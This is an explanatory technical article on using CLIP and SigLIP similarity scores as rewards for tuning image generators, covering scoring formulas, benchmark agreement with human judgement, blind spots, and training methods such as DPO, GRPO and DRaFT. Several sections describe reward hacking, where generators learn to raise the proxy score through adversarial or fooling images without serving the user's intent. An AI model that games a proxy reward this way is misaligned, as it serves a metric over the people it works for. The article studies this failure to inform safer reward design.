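# Image-text embedding models as reward functions: uses, exploitation and safeguards

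## What is an image-text embedding model, and how can its score serve as a reward?

An image-text embedding model is a pair of neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training makes the lists similar when the sentence fits the picture and dissimilar when it does not, so their similarity works as a score for how well the two match. The best-known model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, is a later model with the same basic design.

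Developers use the score to filter web data and to grade image generators and captioning systems. Some also use it as a reward, training a generator to produce outputs that score higher. Using an existing embedding model saves the cost of collecting human opinions, but it is risky because the generator can learn to raise the score in ways that are of no use to the person who wrote the prompt. How far to trust the score depends on what it measures, which follows from how the embedding model learns.

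### Two encoders and one shared space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for 500,000 words and phrases and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that processes the pixels and a text encoder that processes the caption. Each encoder ends with a matrix multiplication that maps its output to a point in a shared space, so one can measure how close a picture is to a sentence. In ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP, that space has 512 dimensions.

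Their first attempt was a network that predicted the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, since people write very different things beside similar pictures. Replacing word prediction with an easier task made learning about four times as efficient: given a batch of pictures and captions, work out which caption belongs to which picture. This is contrastive training. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that it minimises. For a batch of $N$ pairs it is

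$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th image and $y_i$ the vector of its own caption, both rescaled to length one. The index $j$ runs over the whole batch, including the matching pair. The dot product $x_i\cdot y_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Because both vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. The multiplier $t$ is a positive number that the model learns along with its other weights. The first fraction is the probability the model gives the right caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions. The second is the probability it gives the right image for caption $i$. The loss is zero if all these probabilities are one, and it grows as they fall.

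A model can pick out the right caption even when its cosine similarity to the image is low. CLIP's training used batches of 32,768 pairs and capped $t$ at 100. Suppose $t$ is at that cap, the right caption has a cosine of 0.30 with its image, and every wrong one has 0.20. The right caption then gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times the weight of any single wrong one, but with 32,767 wrong ones, its probability is only 40%. If the wrong captions had a cosine of 0.15 instead, its probability would be 99%, and further training on the pair would change the model very little, even though 0.30 is far below 1. This is because the loss depends on the gap between right and wrong captions, not on their absolute scores. The wrong captions are also just the other captions in the batch, mostly about other subjects, so a model can do well at the task without checking every detail of the right one.

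SigLIP's loss treats each image-caption combination in a batch as a separate yes-or-no decision about whether the two match, without comparing it to the other combinations, and adds up the errors. Zhai and colleagues found that this works better than CLIP's loss in batches of fewer than about 16,000 pairs, and that the gap closes as batches grow.

### Cosine similarity and CLIPScore

Both models measure a match by cosine similarity. For an image vector $v$ and a caption vector $c$ it is

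$$\cos(c,v)=\frac{c\cdot v}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. In principle the value can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, never saw a negative one and generally saw values between roughly zero and 0.4, in part because images and texts occupy separate regions of the space (the "modality gap", which *BiCLIP* (2026) notes in SigLIP as well as CLIP). Hessel and colleagues wanted a measure of caption quality that ran from 0 to 1, so they stretched the scale:

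$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0)$$

A cosine of 0.30 thus gives a CLIPScore of 0.75. That is a typical value for a well-matched pair, judging by the thresholds that *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) lists for large web datasets. LAION-400M includes only pairs with a cosine above 0.30, and for the later LAION-2B-en the threshold was 0.28. DataComp includes the best 30% of its pool, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 under CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 under the larger ViT-L/14. Cosines from different versions of CLIP are therefore not on the same scale, and a cosine of 0.30 means little unless the version is known.

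Papers use the name "CLIPScore", or close variants of it, for different scalings of the cosine. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (2025) uses the plain cosine as its reward and calls it "ClipScore". *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the cosine by 100 and reports the result as the CLIP score. The same picture and prompt could therefore score 0.30, 0.75 or 30. When the cosines are positive, rescaling never changes which of two pictures scores higher, but it does matter when a developer adds the score to another term in a training objective.

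### Tuning a generator towards a proxy

Preference tuning is further training that makes a generator (any model that produces images or text) more likely to produce outputs that a person or a scoring model prefers. People are too slow to rate every output during training, so developers use a proxy reward, which is a substitute that a computer can calculate. The embedding score, for example, uses the angle between two vectors as a substitute for a person's judgment of whether the image is a good picture of what the prompt describes.

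Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while serving the true goal worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that if a model is free to adopt any pattern of behaviour, including random ones, a proxy that ranks behaviours differently from the true reward can be unhackable only when one of the two is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. So no practical proxy is safe in principle, and how much optimisation it takes before the harm shows has to be found by experiment. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, add that the usual rewards for image generators are partial by design, since each covers one side of quality,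 such as beauty or agreement with the prompt, and leaves out the others.

Overoptimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it in language models, using a fixed "gold" scoring model in place of human judges. As tuning against a proxy moved a model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the rise as roughly proportional to the square root of the distance from the starting point.

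Distance here is distance from the reference model, the generator as it was before tuning. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, one takes outputs from the tuned model, asks how much more probable each has become than it was under the reference model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A KL penalty charges the generator for this distance, so that training seeks the largest value of

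$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}[R(o,q)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

as Mo and Yun (2026), in *LVRPO*, write it. $R(o,q)$ is the reward for output $o$ to prompt $q$, and the first term is its average over the generator's outputs. $\pi_\theta$ is the generator under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the price per unit of distance. A high price keeps the generator near its starting point and slows the growth of the reward. The choice of scale comes back at this point: in this objective, a switch from the plain cosine to CLIPScore multiplies the reward by 2.5, which has the same effect on training as dividing $\beta$ by 2.5.

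### The appeal of the raw score

A raw embedding reward is a pretrained model's similarity score, used unchanged, with no training on human preferences. This can avoid a large amount of human labelling. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a reward model on around 5 million human votes between pairs of images, which came from more than 100 generators over about fourteen months. CLIP's score needs no such votes. People wrote the 400 million captions CLIP was trained on, but they did so to accompany pictures, not to judge which of two pictures was better.

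The score is also continuous, so it can separate two outputs that a coarser test would score the same. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, one with visible structural flaws and one without, and scored them with several reward functions. A reward based on an object detector tied in 143 pairs, and a tie gives training no signal for preferring one image over the other. HPS, a continuous scorer that other researchers made by fine-tuning CLIP, produced no ties. But a continuous score can still rank images incorrectly, and HPS scored the unflawed image higher in only 108 of the 202 pairs.

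The score is also useful as a reward because it is differentiable. A developer can calculate how to change each pixel slightly to raise the similarity, and pass that information back into an image generator. This does not work directly for captions, because words cannot be changed by small amounts.

Scoring is also fast because it takes one pass through a small model. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues could process about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card. In *Reward-Zero* (2026), a robotics paper, a CLIP reward took about 5 milliseconds per video frame, while a method in which a vision-language model first describes the frame in words took about 2 seconds. On a small test of whether the reward rises as a task nears completion, the CLIP score was right 72% of the time and the best captioning method 67%. However, judging a robot's progress towards one fixed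 goal is a narrower task than judging an open-ended picture.

Many papers also use "CLIP-based" for scorers trained on human preferences. PickScore and HPSv2 start from CLIP and continue its training on people's choices between images, and ImageReward does the same with BLIP, a related model. These scorers are easy to confuse with plain CLIP because the arithmetic is often the same. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one formula for the typical reward model, proportional to the dot product of an image vector and a text vector. But fine-tuning changes the encoders' weights and therefore what they encode. According to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), the fine-tuned scorers agree much better with human preferences but lose the general ability to label images. A success with PickScore is therefore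 weak evidence that plain CLIP would also work as a reward.

### From metric to training reward

Researchers used CLIP on generated images almost as soon as it existed. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's DALL-E, generated 512 images per caption and used CLIP's scores to pick the best matches from the finished images, without changing any of them.

In *VQGAN-CLIP*, Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to generate images, with a method that had been public since April 2021. The program starts with random noise, measures the distance between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, and uses CLIP's gradients to adjust the input of a pretrained image generator. It repeats this 400 times without changing either network's weights. Human raters gave the results an average of 4.6 out of 5 for agreement with the prompt, on twelve prompts that the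 researchers had chosen themselves. The next-best method, a small public version of GLIDE guided by CLIP, averaged 3.3. Gradients from a single view of the image were noisy, so Crowson and colleagues averaged them over many random crops and distortions. They also added a penalty term to reduce patches of unwanted texture in the output.

Nichol and colleagues ran a harder test in December 2021, on a generator with 3.5 billion parameters. They compared CLIP guidance, which steers each step of image generation by CLIP's gradient, with classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of the prompt inside the generator and needs no outside scorer. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score far more, even though a different CLIP model did the final scoring. But human judges thought classifier-free guidance matched the caption better. Their choices gave it an Elo rating (the system that ranks chess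 players) of 110.9, compared with 29.3 for CLIP guidance and −106.2 for no guidance. If these ratings are read in the usual way, CLIP guidance would beat no guidance in about 69 of 100 comparisons and lose to classifier-free guidance in about 62. CLIP guidance did help, but by less than the gain in CLIP score suggested. Nichol and colleagues suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that exploit quirks of the scoring network.

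These uses all left the generator itself unchanged. Hessel and colleagues' 2021 paper proposed CLIPScore as a reinforcement learning reward for models that write literal captions, and *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) put the idea into practice. It tuned a captioning model using the formula with the factor of 2.5, with no human-written caption in the reward. The captions became more detailed and distinctive, but they were often ungrammatical and repeated words. A quirk in the score can do more harm in training than in guidance, where exploiting it spoils one picture. Training builds the exploit into the generator's weights, so it can affect everything the generator produces afterwards.

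Researchers still use image-text similarity scores as rewards. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tune image generators on each of five rewards separately. One is CLIP, which they class under text-image alignment, apart from HPSv2.1 and PickScore. Mo and Yun use a frozen SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP, to score the outputs of a model that both reads and produces images. They combine its similarity score with rule-based checks, such as whether the number of objects is correct.

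## How well does the score agree with human judgement of ordinary images and captions?

Ordinary images are those a generator produces before anyone has tuned it towards the score. On these, CLIP distinguishes good matches from bad ones more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. It does worse when a prompt depends on numbers, word order or negation. On two recent tests of predicting which image people prefer overall, it does about as well as chance.

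### Whether an image fits its prompt

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 550 prompts called Text-Image Alignment Assessment (TIA2). Of these prompts, 100 come mostly from existing collections, 150 ask for between one and six of some object ("three deer"), and 300 ask for two different objects ("a cat and a dog"). The researchers made 50 images per prompt, 27,500 in total, with Stable Diffusion v2.1, an open image generator. An image counted as good if at least two of three people judged that it fitted its prompt, and only 42% of the images met that standard.

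The main measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{good}}>s_{\text{bad}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{good}}=s_{\text{bad}})$$

A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing, and 1 means that every good image outscores every bad one. Kim and colleagues calculated this value separately for each prompt and averaged the results, leaving out prompts whose images all had the same label. This method suits an assessment of the score as a reward, since preference tuning also compares outputs for the same prompt.

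| Scorer | Mixed prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |

CLIP ranks the good image higher in about two of every three pairs on mixed prompts, and in about three of every five on counting prompts. ImageReward and PickScore, which were trained on human choices, do better on all three sets. Some of PickScore's lead may come from its size, because it starts from the much larger ViT-H/14 version of CLIP. All three scorers still make mistakes. For the prompt "a book and a teddy bear", each scored an image that people had rejected above one they had accepted, with CLIP giving 0.352 to the rejected image and 0.324 to the accepted one.

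### Which image people prefer

People choose between images for many reasons besides how well they match the caption, and they often disagree. In *Human Preference Score* (2023), people agreed with each other on 63.5% of image pairs, and CLIP agreed with people on 56.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so CLIP's margin over chance was about half that of people.

The score has agreed less with human choices on newer images. *HPSv3* (2025) tested the large ViT-H/14 version of CLIP, without preference training, on four sets of human choices. It predicted 57.1%, 60.8% and 65.1% of the choices on three older sets but only 48.6% on HPDv3, a new set that includes real photographs and images from stronger generators. One likely reason is that stronger generators usually show the right subject, so people choose between their images on finer points. Fine-tuning the same CLIP model on human choices raised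 its accuracy on HPDv3 to 63.5%, and a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with the same training reached 76.9%, so human labels and the design of the scorer each explain much of the gap.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) compares CLIPScore with multimodal judges, which are large language models with vision, prompted to assess images. On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, CLIPScore matched 51.0% of human preferences, PickScore matched 58.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 75.1%.

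These totals combine how well an image fits the prompt with how attractive it is and whether it has visible flaws. MJ-Bench, another collection of image pairs, tests these separately, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list results for each in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*. With ties left out, CLIPScore was right on 59.5% of pairs that differed in how well they matched the prompt, close to the 62.5% for GPT-4o, a multimodal judge. On pairs that differed in visible flaws, CLIPScore was right on 68.4% and GPT-4o on 98.7%. But CLIPScore often failed to separate the images in the prompt-matching test. When ties were counted as errors, its accuracy there fell to 38.1%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. On safety, CLIPScore was right only a third of the time. A similarity score doesn't account for safety, so it can rank an unsafe image above a safe one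 if the unsafe image matches the text better.

Results for long captions are no more encouraging. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model on image-caption pairs and tried selecting the pairs by their CLIP score. The model was right on 68.5% of Multimodal RewardBench when trained on the highest-scoring quarter, 67.8% when trained on the lowest-scoring quarter and 69.8% when trained on a random selection. The CLIP score was therefore of no use in choosing training data. However, the captions averaged 150 words, and CLIP can process only the start of a text that long.

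### What the score misses

#### Word order and relations

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which models chose between two captions for an image, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose the right one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A "bag of words" is a text treated as a collection of words in no particular order.

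*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) had introduced a stricter test six months earlier. Each of its 400 examples has two images and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". To pass the caption test, a model must choose the right caption for both images. CLIP passed 30.75% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 89.5% for people. To pass the image test, a model must choose the right image for both captions. CLIP passed 10.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing and 88.5% for people. The image test is closer to what a reward for an image generator has to do. CLIP could score below chance without usually choosing the wrong image, because a model that scores the same image higher for both captions is right half the time but never passes.

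The likely cause is that the wrong answers in contrastive training are too easy. If only one caption in the batch mentions a horse, a model can match it to its image from the word "horse" alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of captions in two standard retrieval datasets. Most models matched images to the shuffled captions almost as well as to the originals, so a model can do well at retrieval without learning word order. When the researchers fine-tuned CLIP with reordered captions among the wrong answers, its accuracy on relations rose from 63% to 81%.

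#### Attribute binding

Binding means connecting each property with the right object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested binding with captions like "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same captions with the colours swapped. On three sets of synthetic images, CLIP chose correctly 50%, 51% and 56% of the time.

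Yet both encoders contain the information. On one of those sets, the researchers trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour from CLIP's vectors. The classifiers were right 96% of the time from the image vector and every time from the text vector. The cosine between the two vectors fails to compare this information. A linear adjustment to the text vectors partly fixed this, but a raw embedding reward uses the unadjusted cosine.

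#### Counting

A caption rarely needs to state a number to be matched to the right image. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes image-text training as supplying "essentially no supervision" for quantity. In a test with simple coloured shapes, *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) measured counting accuracy at 20.5% for CLIP and 74.9% for PaliGemma 2, a model that answers in words. Better training data can help. *SITUATE* (2026) reports that Paiss and colleagues raised CLIP's counting accuracy from 33% to 50% with fine-tuning, and to 76% once they had strictly filtered the training examples and balanced small numbers against large ones.

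#### Negation

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the right description of a photo from four. On one set of photos, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description described what was present, but 3% when it described what was absent. The second score is below the 25% expected from guessing because some wrong answers denied the presence of something visible. CLIP largely ignores the "not", so "this image does not include a dog" can seem to match a photo of a dog. A reward with this flaw could favour a crowded beach for the prompt "a beach with no people". Training does little to correct the flaw because negation occurs in at most 0.7% of captions, according to *Not Just What's There* (2026).

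#### Long texts

CLIP reads at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignores the rest. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* altered long captions so that they no longer matched their images. In 43% of 22,000 cases, the change came after the 77-token limit, so the score stayed exactly the same. Across all cases, the median cosine similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294.

### Which blind spots have shrunk

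In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 embedding models on their own benchmark and most of those models on earlier benchmarks. The table compares the small CLIP model from 2021 with a large SigLIP 2 model. In every row but the first, a model passes only if it matches each of two images to its caption and each caption to its image.

| Test | What the model must tell apart | Chance | CLIP ViT-B/32 | SigLIP 2 SO400M |
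|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe++ | Right and altered captions for one image | 50.0% | 65.5% | 75.8% |
| ColorSwap | Objects with their colours exchanged | 16.7% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Winoground | The same words in a different order | 16.7% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| What's Up | Positions such as "on" and "under" | 16.7% | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| CompoSET | Two versions of a scene with one edit | 16.7% | 4.4% | 13.9% |

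Models have improved most clearly at spotting altered captions and exchanged colours, but have barely improved at judging spatial relations. They had not improved at handling negation by early 2025, when Alhamoud and colleagues found that neither larger versions of CLIP nor the newer SigLIP and AIMV2 did better than the original CLIP. Progress on long texts is partial. *Long Story Short* (2025) found that SigLIP, without special training on long captions, finds images from them about as well as models with that training.

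Even the gain on colours may be smaller than it looks. In most earlier tests the two images show different scenes, so a model can match them to their captions using cues unrelated to the intended difference. In CompoSET the two images differ by one edited detail, such as the colour of a metal tin, and the edit changes only 8% of the pixels on average. The 22 models passed between 17% and 52% of the time when the edit gave one object a new colour, but 21 of them passed less than 6% of the time when it swapped the colours of two objects. Delisle and Perona infer that the models systematically favour the wrong pairing. But a model that scores one of the two captions higher with both images would fail just as often, and that bias would do no harm in a reward for images, because the prompt stays the same.

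DreamLIP, which learned from detailed captions, was the exception and passed 18.6% of the colour exchanges. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) also improved SigLIP on several such tests by changing its training objective, without deliberately wrong captions. Part of the weakness therefore comes from how developers train these models. On a sample of 200 CompoSET examples, the multimodal judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, about three times the best embedding model's result on the full set. Two cheaper judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did no better than the embedding models.

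### Why a fair judge can be a poor target

CLIP's mistakes are systematic, so they do not cancel out over thousands of comparisons as random mistakes largely would. A scorer that ranks two-thirds of pairs correctly may therefore be less suitable for training than its accuracy suggests. If the score barely depends on the number of objects in an image, for example, the generator gets almost no reward for producing the right number of dogs, however many comparisons are made. Any feature that does affect the score pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

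Making a long caption wrong lowered the median cosine by 0.009. On the same version of CLIP, the rejected image in the TIA2 example of the book and the teddy bear scored 0.028 higher than the accepted one. Differences that have little to do with correctness can therefore change the score more than correctness does. In a set of ordinary images this only makes the ranking less accurate, but a generator trained on the score can learn to raise it through those differences without making its images more correct.

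Agreement measured before training may also fall during training. As a generator improves at what the score can detect, its outputs come to differ mainly in ways it can't detect. This may be an example of why CLIP's agreement was 65.1% on an older preference set but 48.6% on a newer one, although the two sets also differ in other ways.

A scorer can favour less realistic images even when it is used only to select them. Kim and colleagues used each scorer to select the best of 16, 64 or 256 images from the untuned generator. In some of their examples, the image selected with CLIP looked less realistic when the pool was larger. The generator would have produced all of these images anyway, but training can create fooling images, which score highly for a text they do not depict. A test on ordinary outputs is unlikely to contain such images.

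## How is the score used to train a generator?

Developers use the score in four main ways. They can keep the highest-scoring of several outputs, train on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring outputs, run reinforcement learning with the score as the reward, or calculate directly how the generator's weights should change to raise the score. The first three methods need only the score itself. The fourth also needs the scorer's weights, because it involves calculating how each pixel affects the score.

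### Choosing the best of n samples

The simplest method generates $n$ images for a prompt $q$ and keeps the one with the highest score $s$:

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x_i}\,s(x_i,q),\qquad x_1,\dots,x_n\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)$$

The score can be used to select the best of $n$ generated images, as OpenAI did with DALL-E's 512 images per caption. This leaves the generator unchanged, which limits the harm from a bad score. An image can be selected only if it is among the $n$ samples, so it is at most $n$ times as likely to be the output as it was in a single draw. If an image with a misleadingly high score turns up once in a million draws, the best of 16 will be that image at most 16 times in a million. However, every request requires generating $n$ images.

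A developer can avoid generating and scoring many images for each prompt at time of use by training the generator on the selected images, which means maximising the average of $\log\pi_\theta(x^*\mid q)$. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes several early methods of this kind. Some discard low-scoring images, and others weight each image by its reward. One method generates new images after each round of training and selects again, which Clark and colleagues regard as a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Repeating the selection also loosens the limit on harm, because if training copied the selection perfectly, two rounds of best-of-16 could make an image up to 256 times as likely as it was at first.

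### Training on better-and-worse pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, with one output in each pair labelled as better. People usually supply the labels, but an embedding model can do it too: the higher-scoring output becomes $x^+$ and the other $x^-$. CLIP-DPO, for example, builds pairs this way for multimodal chat models. Training then minimises

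$$L=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^+\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^-\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-\mid q)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Each fraction compares the probability of an output under the tuned generator with its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one. A higher $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to the reference model, as it does in a KL penalty. Most image generators are diffusion models, which do not give an exact probability for a finished image. Versions of DPO for these models estimate the fractions from how accurately each model removes noise from the image.

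The scorer can label all the pairs before training begins, and DPO doesn't need the scorer's gradient. But the labels record only which output scored higher. At the start of training both fractions equal one for every pair, so all pairs get the same weight, whether their scores differ by 0.1 or 0.001. A developer could leave out pairs with close scores, though a bigger gap does not guarantee a correct label, as the earlier example of the book and the teddy bear showed.

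### Reinforcement learning from the score alone

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of $T$ steps, until an image remains. Reinforcement learning treats these steps as a sequence of decisions. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, set out the correspondence. The state is the partly denoised image $x_t$, and the action is the choice of the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The policy is the generator's rule for making that choice. The only reward comes at the end, when the scorer sees the finished image $x_0$. Training tries to maximise the average of that reward:

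$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[s(x_0,q)\right]$$

At each step the generator draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution whose centre the network calculates. The probability of each choice therefore has a simple formula, even though the probability of the finished image does not. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these probabilities to estimate how $J$ changes with the weights:

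$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[s(x_0,q)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,q)\right]$$

DDPO uses the score only as a multiplier, so it works with any scorer that returns a number, even one without a gradient. Cosine scores are nearly always positive, so the update raises the probability of every sampled choice, and only slightly more for the better images. Subtracting an average score from each score $s$ removes most of this shared increase without changing the expected gradient.

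Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the starting noise fully determines the image, so there are no random choices during generation for training to make more or less likely. Flow-GRPO (2025) therefore adds fresh noise at each step and adjusts the step so that, in theory, the distribution of images stays the same. Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 later papers in this line of work in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*. DanceGRPO, one of the best-known related methods, covers both diffusion and flow-matching models.

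A single reward for the finished image does not show which denoising steps contributed to the score. Standard Flow-GRPO gives every step the same credit, although early steps set the layout and late steps fill in the details. If a picture of three dogs scores well for its layout, the late steps that produced a distorted paw get as much credit as the early steps that placed the dogs. DenseGRPO, one of the remedies that Liu and colleagues review, predicts the finished image at each step and credits the step with the change in the predicted image's score.

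In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) address the same problem when there are several rewards. They argue that a reward for matching the prompt is informative once an image's rough layout exists, while a reward for fine detail needs a nearly finished image. Their method gives each reward more weight at the steps where it is most informative. In both of their reward settings, this improved results on every scorer left out of training.

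### How GRPO turns small differences into strong signals

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates a group of images for the same prompt and compares their scores with each other. Each image gets an advantage, which is its distance from the group's average score, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\operatorname{mean}(s)}{\operatorname{std}(s)}$$

Training then maximises

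$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,q)}$$

$\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the generator that produced the group, so $\rho$ is the factor by which a choice's probability has changed since then. Training makes the choices behind an image more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping removes the incentive to move $\rho$ further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the favoured direction. Many versions also add a KL penalty. Like DDPO, GRPO needs only the score.

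Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.281, 0.285, 0.288 and 0.292. Their mean is 0.2865 and their standard deviation is 0.00403. The last image scores 0.0055 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.0055 / 0.00403, or about 1.36. The table compares this group with one that has the same mean and ten times the spread.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, narrow group | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.292 |
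| Advantage | −1.36 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 1.36 |
| Score, wide group | 0.2315 | 0.2715 | 0.3015 | 0.3415 |
| Advantage | −1.36 | −0.37 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

The advantages are identical because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the score differences. This keeps prompts whose images vary widely in score from dominating training. But the four images in the narrow group may be equally good. Their scores span only 0.011, less than half the 0.028 by which CLIP scored the wrong picture of the book and the teddy bear above the right one. GRPO still trains the generator towards the fourth image and away from the first as strongly as if their scores had differed by 0.11.

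GRPO amplifies CLIP's systematic mistakes. If CLIP scores images with a certain texture slightly higher, and the images are otherwise about equal, the textured ones get large positive advantages in group after group. Pref-GRPO is meant to avoid this by comparing images in pairs instead of using their raw scores.

CLIP scores usually vary little among images generated for the same prompt. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that generates an image in four steps. The standard deviation of CLIPScore among images for the same prompt was only about 0.01, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation across the whole batch of prompts. Much of the variation in the score therefore comes from the prompt rather than from how good the image is.

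Lin and colleagues subtract the average for each prompt, as GRPO does, but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation were 0.04, the advantages in the narrow group would be about ±0.14 and ±0.04, so small differences in score would produce only small advantages. Their implementation also adds 0.0001 to the denominator. In ordinary GRPO, a constant of that size would reduce the advantages in the example by only about 2%, so it helps only when scores are almost identical.

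### Passing the gradient back through the sampler

With a differentiable scorer such as CLIP or SigLIP, a developer can calculate the direction of improvement instead of estimating it from many samples. Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), the method that Clark and colleagues introduced, maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q,\,x_T}\left[s\big(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,q,x_T),\,q\big)\right]$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise and "sample" stands for the whole denoising process. The goal is the same as in reinforcement learning, but the gradient comes from the chain rule. The program generates an image, scores it, and calculates how the score would change with each pixel. It then works backwards through the denoising steps to find how each trainable weight affected those pixels. Every operation along the way must be differentiable. This rules out a reward such as the accuracy of text in an image,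 as measured by a text-reading program.

Backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps takes a lot of memory and computation, and Clark and colleagues found that the gradients could become extremely large. They got better results by backpropagating through only the last few steps, and using just the final step gave the best reward for the computing time. ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), introduced in the 2023 ImageReward paper, stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image from there, and scores the prediction.

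Gradients make training much faster. When trained on a scorer of visual appeal, DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. The images improved at first, but eventually the generator produced very similar high-scoring images. Clark and colleagues also used the method to create adversarial examples, so the gradient that improves an image can also be used to find flaws in a scorer.

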